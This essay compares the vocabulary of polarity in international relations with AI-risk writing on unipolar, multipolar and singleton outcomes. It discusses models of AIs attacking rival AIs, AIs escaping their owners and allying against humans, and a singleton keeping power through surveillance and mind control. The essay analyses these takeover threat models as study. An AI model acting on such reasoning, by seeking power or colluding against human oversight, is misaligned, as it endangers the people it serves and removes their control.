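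They tentatively preferred several superintelligences to one. If each new AI had a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, a single superintelligence would have a 90% chance of being hostile or indifferent, but about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side.

The argument depends on how many allies humanity needs, which they left open as a "critical mass". If the chances are independent, ten AIs compare with one as follows:

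| What humanity needs in order to survive | Chance with one AI | Chance with ten AIs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned AI | 10% | 65% |
| At least half of the AIs aligned | 10% | 0.2% |

Having more AIs helps a great deal if humanity needs only one friendly AI, but is disastrous if half of them must be friendly. The chances of each AI being friendly may also not be independent. If every company uses the same methods, those methods may work for all of the AIs or for none, in which case extra AIs add no safety.

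### Lag, attack and defence

To estimate which outcome is likelier, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model with four lengths of time. *T* is how long an AI takes to become free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence. *A* is how long it then needs to attack, and *D* is how long it needs to defend itself. *L* is how far the second AI lags behind the first. The first AI can attack at time *T* + *A*, and the second is safe from time *L* + *T* + *D*. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first:

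*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, or more simply *A* < *L* + *D*

Nobody knows these times, so the calculation treats them as uncertain quantities. In one example, the lag (*L*) averages 15 days, an attack (*A*) 30 and a defence (*D*) 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. *L* + *D* − *A* then averages −12 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 9) ≈ 4.4, and the chance of a unipolar outcome is 0.3%. If the average lag were 30 days, the chance would be about 75%.

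*T* cancels out, so takeoff length makes no difference in this model, contrary to Bostrom's argument. The result depends on assuming that *T* is the same for both AIs and that a completed defence always works. Takeoff could still matter indirectly, because an AI that came out of it more capable would need less time to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought it fairly likely that defending takes longer than attacking, and that the lag is longer than an attack. Either would guarantee a unipolar outcome. They based the first judgement on computer security. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in a system, the defender is safe only if both find the same one. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws does much better.

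They then let the AIs choose whether to attack. Let *W* be the value to the first AI of a successful attack, *F* the value of a failed one and *N* the value of not attacking. The AI attacks if its chance of success is greater than

(*N* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

With *W* = 1,000, *N* = 10 and *F* = 0, this gives the 1% threshold of Yudkowsky's 2008 example. If a failed attack brought heavy retaliation, so that *F* = −1,000, the AI would need a chance of success of just over 50%.

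AIs would also be more cautious if they did not know whether they were ahead, or if they had many rivals, since an attacker would have to defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggested making failed attacks worse for the attacker, keeping AIs uncertain about one another's progress, and using software to find and fix security flaws. More AI projects would also make a unipolar outcome less likely, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein did not clearly recommend this, because humanity would then find it harder to agree not to build dangerous AIs, or to detect and disable them.

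### An alliance against humans

The most serious problem for the argument that multipolar scenarios are safer is that several AIs might cooperate against humans. LessWrong's glossary entry on multipolar scenarios, by Raemon and Dakara, links to an essay by Thane Ruthenis that argues for expecting such an alliance even among AIs with conflicting goals. European empires are a precedent. They fought one another constantly but still conquered much of the world, and their rivalry did little to protect the people they conquered.

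Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hoped that humans could protect themselves by joining coalitions, as small states do. But small states have territory, soldiers or votes to offer, and it's unclear what humans could offer a superintelligence. Their models also leave out bargaining. They argued that AIs could not trust one another to reveal their strength honestly or to keep a bargain once they could gain by breaking it. If so, alliances are less likely, both those against humans and those that include them. If AIs can make binding agreements, they can make them without humans, as the three factory networks do in Critch's fastest story.

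A reader of the draft pointed out that AIs bound by an unbreakable agreement might behave like a single agent pursuing a compromise among their goals. The outcome could then be called multipolar because there are many AIs, or unipolar because they decide as one agent. The safety argument therefore requires that some of the AIs be willing to side with humans against the others, not just that there be many of them.

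### Nations as the poles

Texts written since 2025 again count states and human institutions as the poles. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay that cites the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, applies Bostrom's test to nations, the units of international relations. It calls an outcome unipolar if one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future, and multipolar if no nation has such an advantage before the end of the century. The third possibility is an existential catastrophe, in which humanity loses control or dies out. The essay counts this as a catastrophe even if AIs then form a unipolar or multipolar order of their own.

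*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a multipolar story in which the nuclear powers move all advanced AI work to a single site, inspect one another, and build one superintelligence that serves all their governments. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would call this unipolar, because there is only one superintelligence. In Bostrom's terms it might be a singleton formed by treaty. In another story, a state gains a decisive advantage and then gives it up so that everyone can have a roughly equal say. The essay lists this as multipolar too, although it doesn't fit its own definition.

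The essay also gives rough probabilities. The leading project has a two-thirds chance of aiming for a unipolar outcome, and such an attempt has a one-quarter chance of avoiding catastrophe. An attempt at a multipolar outcome is half as likely but has a three-quarters chance of avoiding catastrophe. This gives

unipolar: 2/3 × 1/4 ≈ 17%

multipolar: 1/3 × 3/4 = 25%

and leaves 58% for catastrophe. If the leading project were certain to aim for a multipolar outcome, the risk of catastrophe would fall to 25%.

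These numbers are one person's judgement, but they show how the essay uses the two words. "Unipolar" and "multipolar" are also names for policies. A state that wants a unipolar outcome needs secrecy, speed and military research, while states that want a multipolar one need inspections, openness and treaties. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* favours the multipolar policy because a secret race leaves little time for safety work and might provoke a nuclear war if rivals discovered it.

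Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines a multipolar world as one where many humans and human institutions, including companies and governments, hold power, and no single actor can ignore the united opposition of the rest. By this definition, the world has always been multipolar, even during Krauthammer's "unipolar moment". The definition excludes only an "extreme, unprecedented form of unipolarity".

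Bales assumes a multipolar world without arguing that it is safe or will last. The paper also assumes that change is slow enough for humans to follow and that no AI has unlimited ambitions. These assumptions set aside the usual AI takeover stories, so that Bales can ask whether catastrophe is possible without a takeover. The proposed answer is a "polycrisis", in which cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, accidents and unemployment do much more damage together than separately. For instance, a cyberattack that shut down hospitals would kill more people during an epidemic. Bales also considers a growing concentration of wealth and power among the harms, so a polycrisis that began in a multipolar world could leave far fewer actors able to check one another.

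## What counts as a pole in international relations and in AI writing

Anyone counting poles must first decide what can be one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences, Bales counts people and human institutions, and *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is about nations. Scholars of international relations mostly avoid the problem by counting only states. Waltz gave the theoretical reasons for this in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), but they depend on assumptions about states that may not hold for AI systems.

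### What Waltz assumed about states

Waltz described the *structure* of a political system in three parts. The first is whether the system is hierarchical, meaning someone has authority over the units, or anarchic, meaning nobody does. The second is whether the units do different jobs, as a court and a parliament do. The third is how capabilities are distributed among the units.

Waltz thought international politics was anarchic, meaning that nobody has authority over states, so each must look after itself. Every state therefore does much the same jobs, such as raising taxes, making laws and defending its territory, though some do them far better than others. In his theory, anarchic systems differ in structure only in how capabilities are distributed among states. Waltz summarised that distribution by the number of great powers, which is the system's polarity.

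Waltz took this approach from economics. By treating each firm as a single actor in pursuit of profit, an economist can say how a market with three firms will differ from one with three hundred without knowing who runs them. Waltz treated each state as a single actor that seeks at least to survive. He knew that governments quarrel internally and that states want many other things, but a state must survive to achieve almost any of them. He also allowed that a state might prefer to merge with another. He considered such assumptions neither true nor false, and thought a theorist should keep them only if they helped to explain something.

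The theory also depends on great powers being few and easy to recognise. Waltz ranked states by population and territory, resources, economic strength, military strength, and political stability and competence. He thought common sense was enough to identify the great powers.

### Disputes over the count

In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) turn Waltz's ranking into two conditions for being a pole. A pole has an especially large share of the capabilities that states use to get what they want, and it excels in every kind of capability. They accept the conventional dates for multipolarity, bipolarity and unipolarity, but treat each type of system as an ideal that real systems only approximate. For example, the Cold War was never perfectly bipolar, and analysts disputed whether the Soviet Union had the full range of capabilities.

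Deciding whether the world is unipolar takes judgement as well as figures. In 2006, according to Ikenberry and colleagues' data, the United States produced 46% of the combined output of seven major powers and accounted for 66% of their military spending. Taagepera and Nemčok's formula for the effective number of states, applied to these seven, gives about 3.7 powers by output and 2.2 by military spending, neither of which is close to one. Scholars who called the world unipolar were judging that the United States was far enough ahead to be in a class of its own, and no formula determines how far ahead that is.

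The ranking of states below the top depends just as much on the test. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro sorts these states by whether they could hope to avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war. By this test, North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, is a major power, while Japan, which had the world's second-largest economy in 2006, is a minor one.

In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks (2023) argues that the world is still neither bipolar nor multipolar. Brooks concedes that the United States no longer dominates on every measure, but says that it does on "the right ones" and that other countries are not combining against it as they did against leading states in earlier periods. Critics answer that great powers have never had to be equals. Austria-Hungary counted as one before 1914, although it was much weaker than Germany. The critics are right about how historians have used the term "great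 power", but their looser standard also admits more doubtful cases.

Some scholars object to the assumptions behind counting poles. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), on the Cuban missile crisis, traced several puzzling Soviet moves to the routines of separate organisations, which is hard to reconcile with treating a state as a single actor. John Ruggie complained that Waltz's theory could not explain how medieval Europe, where kings, bishops and emperors had overlapping authority over the same land, became modern Europe. Ikenberry and colleagues add that resources are not the same as influence, so the number of poles is at best part of an explanation.

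### Copies, owners and goals

An AI with stable goals might fit the assumption of a single actor better than a state does, since it would have no ministries with competing aims. But it is hard to say where one AI ends and another begins if, for example, three companies in two countries each train a model and run a thousand copies of it, and all three models turn out to have the same goals for the world.

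| What one counts | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 2 | Bipolar |
| Companies | 3 | Multipolar |
| Running copies | 3,000 | Multipolar |
| Goals | 1 | Unipolar |

How best to count poles depends on who can enforce a decision. If the companies can retrain their models or switch them off, the companies are better candidates for poles than the models are, and if governments can give the companies orders, governments are better candidates still. If the models escape control and can work together, their common goal matters more to the count than who made them. This problem seldom arises with states. China and the Soviet Union became rivals even though they had much the same official ideology.

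Waltz's assumption that states seek to survive partly carries over to AI, since many writers on AI expect almost any goal to give an AI a reason to stay in existence and gather power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein include only power-seeking AIs in their definitions. But an AI may not care whether it achieves its goal itself. It might accept deletion if a copy will carry on the work, as the members of Shulman's superorganisms do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the victim of a successful attack the worst possible outcome. That is reasonable if the two AIs have opposed goals, but an AI that wants the same future as its rival has little to lose from defeat.

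The jobs AI systems do vary much more than those of states. One may design drugs while another runs a warehouse, and each can specialise because somebody else supplies its electricity, chips and legal protection. In this they are more like firms, which operate under a government, than like states. An AI that broke away from its owners would have to secure its own supplies and protection, and the more it succeeded, the better Waltz's description of states would fit it. Until then, a government, an owner and paying customers all have some control over what a model does, an arrangement closer to medieval Europe as Ruggie describes it than to a system of sovereign states.

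Great powers also rise and fall slowly enough for scholars to debate them, whereas AIs could multiply or merge within hours. An AI's owners could also change its goals overnight, turning an ally into an enemy without changing its strength or the number of poles. Waltz deliberately left the particular aims of states out of his theory. A writer on AI risk can hardly leave out the goals of AIs, because whether the strongest AI's goals include human survival may matter more than how many AIs there are.

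The concept of capabilities is easier to apply to AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein convert computing power, material resources and intelligence into the time an AI needs to attack or defend. This lets them rank AIs on one scale, whereas Waltz had to weigh many things together. They note that in ordinary military planning each side compares its strength with the other's at a single moment, but an AI with a head start can use its strength before its rival is ready.

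### One great power and no ruler

The largest mismatch is in how much the strongest power can control everyone else. For Monteiro, a unipolar system has many legally equal states but exactly one great power. It is anarchic because that state's power has limits, so others can act independently on matters they care about more than it does. If it grew strong enough to control how all the others behaved abroad, Monteiro would call it a *hegemon* and the system hierarchical, and his theory of unipolarity would no longer apply.

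A singleton is even further from unipolarity than Monteiro's hegemon is, because Bostrom expects a singleton to control internal matters too. Monteiro's hegemon could leave each country in charge of its own taxes and police.

| Arrangement | In international relations | In AI risk writing |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more great powers | Multipolar | Multipolar |
| Two great powers | Bipolar | Multipolar |
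| One great power among independent states | Unipolar | Multipolar, as long as no agent has taken over |
| One power that can control how all others behave abroad | Hegemony, a kind of hierarchy | A singleton only if it also controls what happens inside them |
| One government for the whole world | World state or empire | Singleton, often called "unipolar" |

Some singletons are not hierarchies. If everyone enforced the same moral code on everyone else, nobody would outrank anybody. That world would be anarchic by Waltz's definition, but it could still be a singleton by Bostrom's. So even a singleton without a ruler ends anarchy in the sense that matters to Bostrom, which is the inability of separate powers to coordinate.

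The two vocabularies also differ in how they describe a power that could rule the world but chooses not to. Monteiro's definition depends on what the strongest state *can* control, so such a power would already be a hegemon. Bostrom would say it had a decisive strategic advantage but had not yet formed a singleton.

Writers who treat "unipolar" and "singleton" as synonyms leave out the case in the third row of the table. In Hoffman's *Paths to singleton*, an AI takeoff ends either with a single superintelligent agent controlling everything or with several agents each controlling some resources. A world in which one AI held nine-tenths of all resources and thousands of others shared the rest would count as the second outcome, as would a world of ten equal AIs. Yet people in those two worlds would face very different choices. In the world with one dominant AI, they would mainly have to decide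 whether to resist it, bargain with it or join it.

Monteiro writes that a leading state can defend the existing order, try to change it in its own favour, or withdraw and let others change it. An AI company with a large lead could do any of these, but only the second leads naturally towards a singleton. A writer who has already called the situation a singleton has no reason to ask which strategy the leader will choose.

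The confusion can also make a forecast unclear. One prediction-market question has a title that begins "There will be only one superintelligence" and goes on to specify that this lasts long enough for a singleton to form. The question's detailed wording requires only that the superintelligence become "more powerful than any single government", and equates this with a unipolar takeoff. Measured by military spending, the United States in 2006 was well ahead of any other single government, spending nine times as much as Britain, the next highest spender among the major powers. But it accounted for 46% of the world total, so all the others together spent more. Someone who expects a superintelligence to outmatch each government separately, but not all of them combined, would bet yes on the detailed wording and no on the title. The market's 64% is therefore hard to interpret.

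A reader who learns that the world has been unipolar since about 1990 may also wrongly think that we have some experience of living under something like a singleton. Monteiro does not count even Bostrom's best historical example, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, as unipolar, because Soviet armies had the upper hand on land in Europe and Asia. If Monteiro is right, the United States was not yet the only great power when Bostrom thought it might have been able to found a singleton.

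The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, asks whether a global hegemon will emerge from takeoff. "Hegemon" is a better word than "unipolar" because it at least suggests that one power controls the others.

### Why there is no bipolar scenario

Bipolarity was the central case for Cold War theorists, but AI writers rarely treat it as a separate kind of future. Two powers are enough for a multipolar scenario under the definition Raemon and Dakara give. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* has no bipolar category either, although its poles are nations and a race between two of them would be an obvious case.

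Waltz and AI writers differ over which changes in the number of poles matter most. Waltz still held in 2000 that politics changes significantly when the number of great powers falls to two or to one. When there are three or more, each depends partly on allies of its own size, which may desert it, but when there are only two, neither has such allies available. Most AI writers want to know whether one agent's goals will decide the future. A second agent that cannot be overruled is enough to prevent this, and a third makes less difference. They may also expect the number to change too quickly for an exact count to be useful.

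Even so, the simplest models in *The Polarity Problem* have exactly two AIs. The leader can win if its attack time *A* is less than the follower's lag *L* and defence time *D* together. When either AI may attack, the follower can also win against a leader that chooses to defend, but only if

*A* + *L* < *D*

If the second AI lags the first by 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, neither AI can win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this result multipolar. If the two AIs were about equally strong, a Cold War theorist would call it bipolar. If the leader were much stronger and the follower could only defend itself, Monteiro would call it unipolar, with the follower as a major power.

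The difference between two and three powers matters in these models because the leader must defeat every rival to gain sole control. If it has an independent 80% chance of defeating each one, its chance of sole control is 80% with one rival, 64% with two and 13% with nine. A two-power world is the only kind in which one successful attack is enough to gain sole control, so it deserves a name even in a vocabulary designed for discussing singletons.

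The number of poles also affects whether humans could protect themselves by joining a coalition of AIs. Waltz argued that allies matter less to superpowers than to the great powers of a multipolar world. When China broke with the Soviet Union, the balance between the two superpowers hardly changed. By this reasoning, humans would have less bargaining power with two dominant AIs than with five of similar strength, where a small contribution might determine which coalition is stronger.

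### A theory or only its words?

AI writers seem to have borrowed the terms without most of the theory. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought political science relevant to multipolar scenarios only so far as one could separate its findings from the accidents of human experience. Someone applying Waltz's theory would have first defined the units, and would have kept separate categories for two powers and for one great power under anarchy.

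Some evidence points the other way. Bostrom thinks a multipolar world is easier to study than a singleton because competitors constrain one another, and Waltz has a very similar reason for studying structure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein place their model among formal models of conflict, including work by the political scientist James Fearon. But those models concern attack and defence more than polarity, and Bostrom's reasoning probably resembles Waltz's because both drew on economists' accounts of competition.

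Borrowing the words without the theory can be sensible. Monteiro says his own definitions are neither right nor wrong and should be judged by their usefulness, as Waltz had said of assumptions. Finer distinctions have not always helped international relations scholars. They described American power after the Cold War as an empire, a hegemony, an imperium and even "uni-multipolarity", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's name for a world with one superpower and several major powers. Ikenberry and colleagues thought that so many terms obscured more than they revealed. In AI writing, where nobody yet knows what the most powerful agents will be, people can use a rough division between one and many before they agree on anything else.

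Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, contrasts unipolar "singletons" with a stable distribution of power among many agents. Millidge argues that the second is more likely because extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, hardware has physical limits, and the gaps between competitors are narrow. A reader can follow and dispute the argument using only this rough division, without a theory of great powers. These are reasons to doubt that one AI will race ahead of the rest, but they have little bearing on a singleton formed by treaty, which would not require anyone to have a lead.

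## Which arrangement is stable in international relations and in AI writing

Scholars of international relations counted great powers to learn which number was most stable. In 1964 Deutsch and Singer called a system stable if it was likely to keep its essential features, avoid domination by one nation, preserve most of its members and escape large-scale war. They argued that having more great powers made these outcomes more likely.

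Their argument begins with arithmetic. Among *n* powers there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs, and each power has to divide its attention among *n* − 1 others.

| Great powers | Pairs | Attention each power can give each other power, if it divides it equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% |

With more pairs of countries, two that oppose each other on one issue are more likely to need each other on another, which discourages lasting hostility. Deutsch and Singer assumed that a country must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two start moving towards war. If the minimum were 30%, a figure invented here, a country that divided its attention equally among the other powers would reach it in a system of three, where each rival gets 50%, but not in a system of five, where each gets 25%.

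The conclusion depends on there being such a minimum. Five powers have more attention in total than two, so if the danger rose in proportion to attention, five would be more dangerous. Powers may also divide their attention unequally, concentrating on one other power and ignoring most of the rest.

Deutsch and Singer acknowledged that they had left out radical changes in weapons, including very large nuclear arsenals. They concluded that even a multipolar system would eventually destroy itself, though a tightly bipolar one was much less stable. They hoped a multipolar world would give people time to find a more dependable basis for order.

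Waltz, also writing in 1964, agreed that more powers meant divided attention but thought this led to miscalculation. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* summarises the rest of Waltz's case. The United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and strike back, which deterred both. They were also strong enough to restrain their allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Germany was in a weaker position in 1914. Austria-Hungary was its only ally among the European powers, and Germany gave it a "blank check" in its quarrel with Serbia, which helped turn that quarrel into a world war.

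### Balancing against the strongest state

Many of these theories predict that states will *balance*, or act to stop any one state from dominating the others. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances.

The standard examples of balancing are the coalitions against the Habsburg emperor Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. Levy (2002) points out in *War and Peace* that all these rulers threatened to dominate Europe by land. Balance-of-power theories do not necessarily predict a coalition against a rich naval power with a small army, such as nineteenth-century Britain, because it poses little direct threat to other great powers' territory.

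Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, expected states to balance against the United States eventually. He called unipolarity "the least durable of international configurations" because a dominant state weakens itself by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because weaker states worry about what it will do later even if it behaves with restraint. He could not predict from his theory how long a new balance would take to form.

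In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. In his view, the United States was so far ahead in every element of power that no state could match it for decades. No state would compete for leadership because none could expect to win. Weaker states would side with the United States because they had too much to lose by opposing it, and the United States could settle quarrels among them. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this arrangement was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

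### Is unipolarity peaceful?

Monteiro agreed that great powers cannot fight one another when there is only one, but thought this left out most wars. In a bipolar or multipolar world, a weak state in conflict with one great power may find another to protect it. In a unipolar world, it has no protector. If the weak state doubts the great power's intentions, it may build up its own weapons, and the great power may attack to stop it. If the great power withdraws, the other states may fight among themselves.

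Monteiro supported this with figures on wars between states. A "great-power year" is one great power in one year, so a year with six great powers counts as six great-power years. The last row of the table is calculated from his counts.

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of them spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
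| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Such wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

Monteiro measures how often a typical great power fights, and by that measure unipolarity is by far the most warlike system. The unipolar figure covers only one country over 22 years. But wars involving any great power were more frequent under multipolarity, because there were more great powers to start or join them.

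Wohlforth (2012) called the measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He argued that the years since 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern state system formed in the seventeenth century, whether judged by the number of wars, the number of deaths or the chance that any given state was at war. He accepted that peace among the major powers depended partly on the United States choosing to stay involved. He also doubted that weak states had been safer with a protector, since many scholars think superpower rivalry made regional wars deadlier.

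The two positions are compatible, because a world can have few wars overall while its strongest state fights often. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) compares American interventions before and after 1990, counting threats and displays of force as well as wars, and finds that they became more frequent.

### What happens when people count wars

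Studies over longer periods disagree, partly because they define polarity differently. Wayman measured the major powers' capabilities roughly every five years from 1815 to 1965 and compared each measurement with the wars of the next five years. He classed power as bipolar whenever the two strongest states held more than half of the total. Three-quarters of the wars in multipolar periods were large, and three-quarters of those in bipolar periods were small. But wars were no more frequent in multipolar periods, which made up 34% of the time and had 27% of the wars.

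This only partly supports Waltz. Under Wayman's definition, about two-thirds of the period was bipolar, although conventional histories describe nearly all of it as multipolar. Most of the years he counts as bipolar therefore did not resemble the Cold War.

Wayman also measured how far alliances had divided the powers into blocs. Looser alliances tended to be followed by less war in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would have expected, but by more war in the nineteenth. The division into blocs had almost no correlation with the concentration of power, so a system could be bipolar in one sense and multipolar in the other. Waltz may have been right about power, and Deutsch and Singer about alliances. Wayman treated the results as preliminary, since states also form and leave alliances because they expect a war.

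The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita reached the opposite result for twentieth-century alliances. He counted blocs among all states, applied the formula for pairs, and found that more pairs went with more war. Wayman objected that this method treated Finland and Mongolia as a bloc in 1960. Adding that bloc to the ten others raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, the same effect as adding NATO. The formula gives every pair equal weight, however little the two blocs interact.

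Thompson (1986), in *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare*, covered the years 1494 to 1983. War between global powers was least likely in unipolar and nearly unipolar years, slightly likelier in bipolar years and much likelier in multipolar ones, though in some periods bipolarity was as dangerous as multipolarity. Thompson's data end seven years before most scholars say unipolarity began. He found earlier cases of unipolarity because he was testing a theory of global leadership, and as Levy explains, such theories usually look at finance, trade and naval power. By that standard, Britain could lead the world while several armies in Europe were stronger than its own.

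Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, criticised Waltz for relying on three cases, the Cold War and the periods before each of the two world wars. Hopf studied Europe from 1495 to 1559, when the number of great powers changed but the level of instability did not. He thought instability depended more on how easy it was, or seemed, to attack successfully, and on whether conquest made a state stronger.

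Even the long peace of the Cold War is weak evidence for bipolarity. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller gives the historical average as one or two big wars a century and says that too little time has passed since 1945 to rule out that nothing has changed. If big wars occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is

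*e*^(−*rt*)

The chance of no war during the 44 years of Monteiro's bipolar period is 64% if wars average one a century and 41% if they average two. A peace of that length would therefore not be surprising even if polarity made no difference.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Some of the disagreement is about what "stability" means. In 1964 Waltz, like Deutsch and Singer, included both peace and durability in his definition. By 1979 he meant only durability, and in 1993 he called his earlier usage a mistake. Wohlforth then went back to the 1964 definition, and Monteiro gave up the word.

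"Stable" can mean that there is no major war, that the arrangement persists, or that its members survive. These outcomes don't always occur together. The Cold War ended without a major war between the superpowers, but bipolarity ended too, and so did the Soviet Union.

| Meaning | In international relations | In AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| No major war | Wohlforth's claim that unipolarity is peaceful | Hanson's warning about total war; the fear in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* that a secret AI race could provoke a nuclear one |
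| The arrangement persists | Waltz from 1979 onwards | Bostrom's permanent singleton; Atkins's question about the "stable state"; Bostrom's suggestion that a multipolar outcome may turn into a singleton |
| Its members survive | Part of Deutsch and Singer's definition | Hanson's hope that humans will keep their property; Critch's stories of extinction; Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for several superintelligences |

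AI writers are often interested in the survival of people who may not be among the powers. In Critch's main story, automated companies trade peacefully and their network grows more secure while humanity dies out. That world is stable in the first two senses but catastrophic in the third. The same would be true of a singleton that killed everyone outside it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a "stable" future is a good one until the author says what would last and for whom.

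### Could a singleton last for ever?

Bostrom wrote that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", using "stable" to mean persistent. He thought this could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He needed no such condition for external challenges because a singleton has no independent neighbours.

A singleton is stable partly by definition, because Bostrom defines it as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A world government that fell to a rebellion would have lost this ability or never had it. The substantial question is whether anything could keep the ability indefinitely.

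A low but constant risk of collapse is not enough, because over a long enough time it becomes a near certainty, as in Bostrom's calculation about human property. To have a real chance of lasting for ever, a singleton must keep reducing the risk. Suppose that it has a 10% chance of collapse in its first century, 5% in its second, and half as much again in each later one. Its chance of never collapsing is then

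0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81%

So Bostrom's claim is coherent, but it requires security to improve faster than new dangers appear. Whether that is possible depends on how a singleton would deal with the things that end the dominance of states.

One of these is uneven growth. A state with a tenth of the leader's output, growing at 8% a year against the leader's 2%, catches up in about 40 years. The leader can rarely do much about this short of war. Levy's clearest example of a military attack caused almost entirely by a shift in power is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and he doubts that Israel would have bombed an Egyptian one. A singleton controls taxation and the allocation of territory, so it could use gentler methods, such as taxing a fast-growing region more heavily or dividing it in two. This would be harder across interstellar distances, because news of the growth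 would arrive years late.

The spread of technology is harder to stop. A leading state loses its advantage when foreigners copy or rediscover what it knows. A singleton has no foreign rivals, but one of its own inhabitants might discover a weapon it can't resist. To prevent this, it would have to watch research closely or stay ahead of every researcher. A superintelligent machine might manage to stay ahead, but a world republic would probably have to restrict science.

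A singleton would avoid the usual form of overextension because it would have no foreign commitments and no rival to overtake it while it wasted its strength. But Waltz also cited research on 336 political systems by the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, which supported the view that empires decay mainly because concentrated power invites misuse. This can happen without a rival, and a singleton's power would be more concentrated than any state's has ever been. How far the problem applies to a machine depends on whether officials misuse power because they are human or because nobody can correct them. A machine with mistaken beliefs about the world would also have nobody to correct it.

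Internal division is the greatest danger for a singleton made up of many parties. Waltz observed that the last four grand coalitions, two against Napoleon and one in each world war, broke up after they won. An alliance that took control of the whole world would likewise lose the enemy that had united it. Levy gives the Roman Empire as a rare exception to anarchy. It did not last either, though it had neighbours and so was never a singleton.

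Mind control would reduce this danger by changing what people want, and surveillance would reduce it by catching rebels early, but someone must then watch the people who run the surveillance. A single AI could avoid that problem by using copies of itself, provided their goals stayed the same. It would also need no heirs, so it would avoid the fights over succession that many monarchies have had. A democratic republic has fewer options because it exists partly to let people change their minds, and they might vote to dissolve it. The singletons most likely to last forever are therefore the ones that would be hardest to correct if they went wrong.

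### Threats that no agency can prevent

*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, raises a more basic objection. An *inevitable threat* eventually eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it. A *universal* inevitable threat would do this to every possible agency. If one exists, no agency can prevent every threat to itself, so none has the first power in Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

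The most likely candidate is the end of the universe. In a heat death, no usable energy remains, so nothing can process information. Space might instead expand fast enough to tear everything apart, or collapse to a point. Agencies might also run out of some other essential resource first. Another possibility is vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and a bubble of altered physics spreads at the speed of light.

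The objection is correct if Bostrom meant "any threats" and "perpetually" literally, but it weakens the rest of his argument only a little. A singleton that lasted until the heat death would still have decided the whole future of life from Earth, and the heat death would not replace it with a rival. Bostrom could fix the definition by limiting it to threats that some agency could in principle prevent.

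Threats from other agencies are more troublesome. According to the post, no agency could create a threat that is both universal and inevitable, because that agency could have chosen not to create it. But an agency could create something that a particular singleton could not stop. If two distant singletons expanded until they met, neither would be a singleton any longer, and surveillance at home would not have prevented it.

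### Could AI powers check one another?

People who dislike the idea of a permanent singleton sometimes hope that several AI powers would balance against each other as states do, stopping any one of them from taking over. But balancing among states has depended on conditions that AIs may not meet.

The first difference is how much time rivals have to respond. Napoleon's opponents lost several wars to him, recovered and formed new coalitions. Waltz didn't need to give a date when he said that a balance would return "tomorrow", because a state that dominates for twenty years usually leaves the others in existence. If an AI can disable its rivals within days, a coalition that needs months to form is useless. Bostrom's second transition, in which one of several AI powers makes a further leap, carries the same danger.

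States must also recognise the threat. A leading AI company that sells useful services to everybody looks more like Victorian Britain than Napoleonic France. According to Levy, states have been slow to unite against powers of that kind. This did little harm in Britain's case because Britain could not have conquered Europe. An AI could gain influence in the same quiet way but also have the means of conquest.

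Enough of the weaker powers must then be willing to resist. Suppose that a leader has 40% of all military strength and six others have 10% each. Five of the six must join to outweigh it. If each has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that at least five do is

0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 ≈ 66%

Each weaker AI would prefer to leave the burden of resisting the leader to the others, and the leader can offer one or two of them a share of what it gains. Wohlforth's argument that weak states side with the strongest when resistance is too burdensome applies at least as well to AIs.

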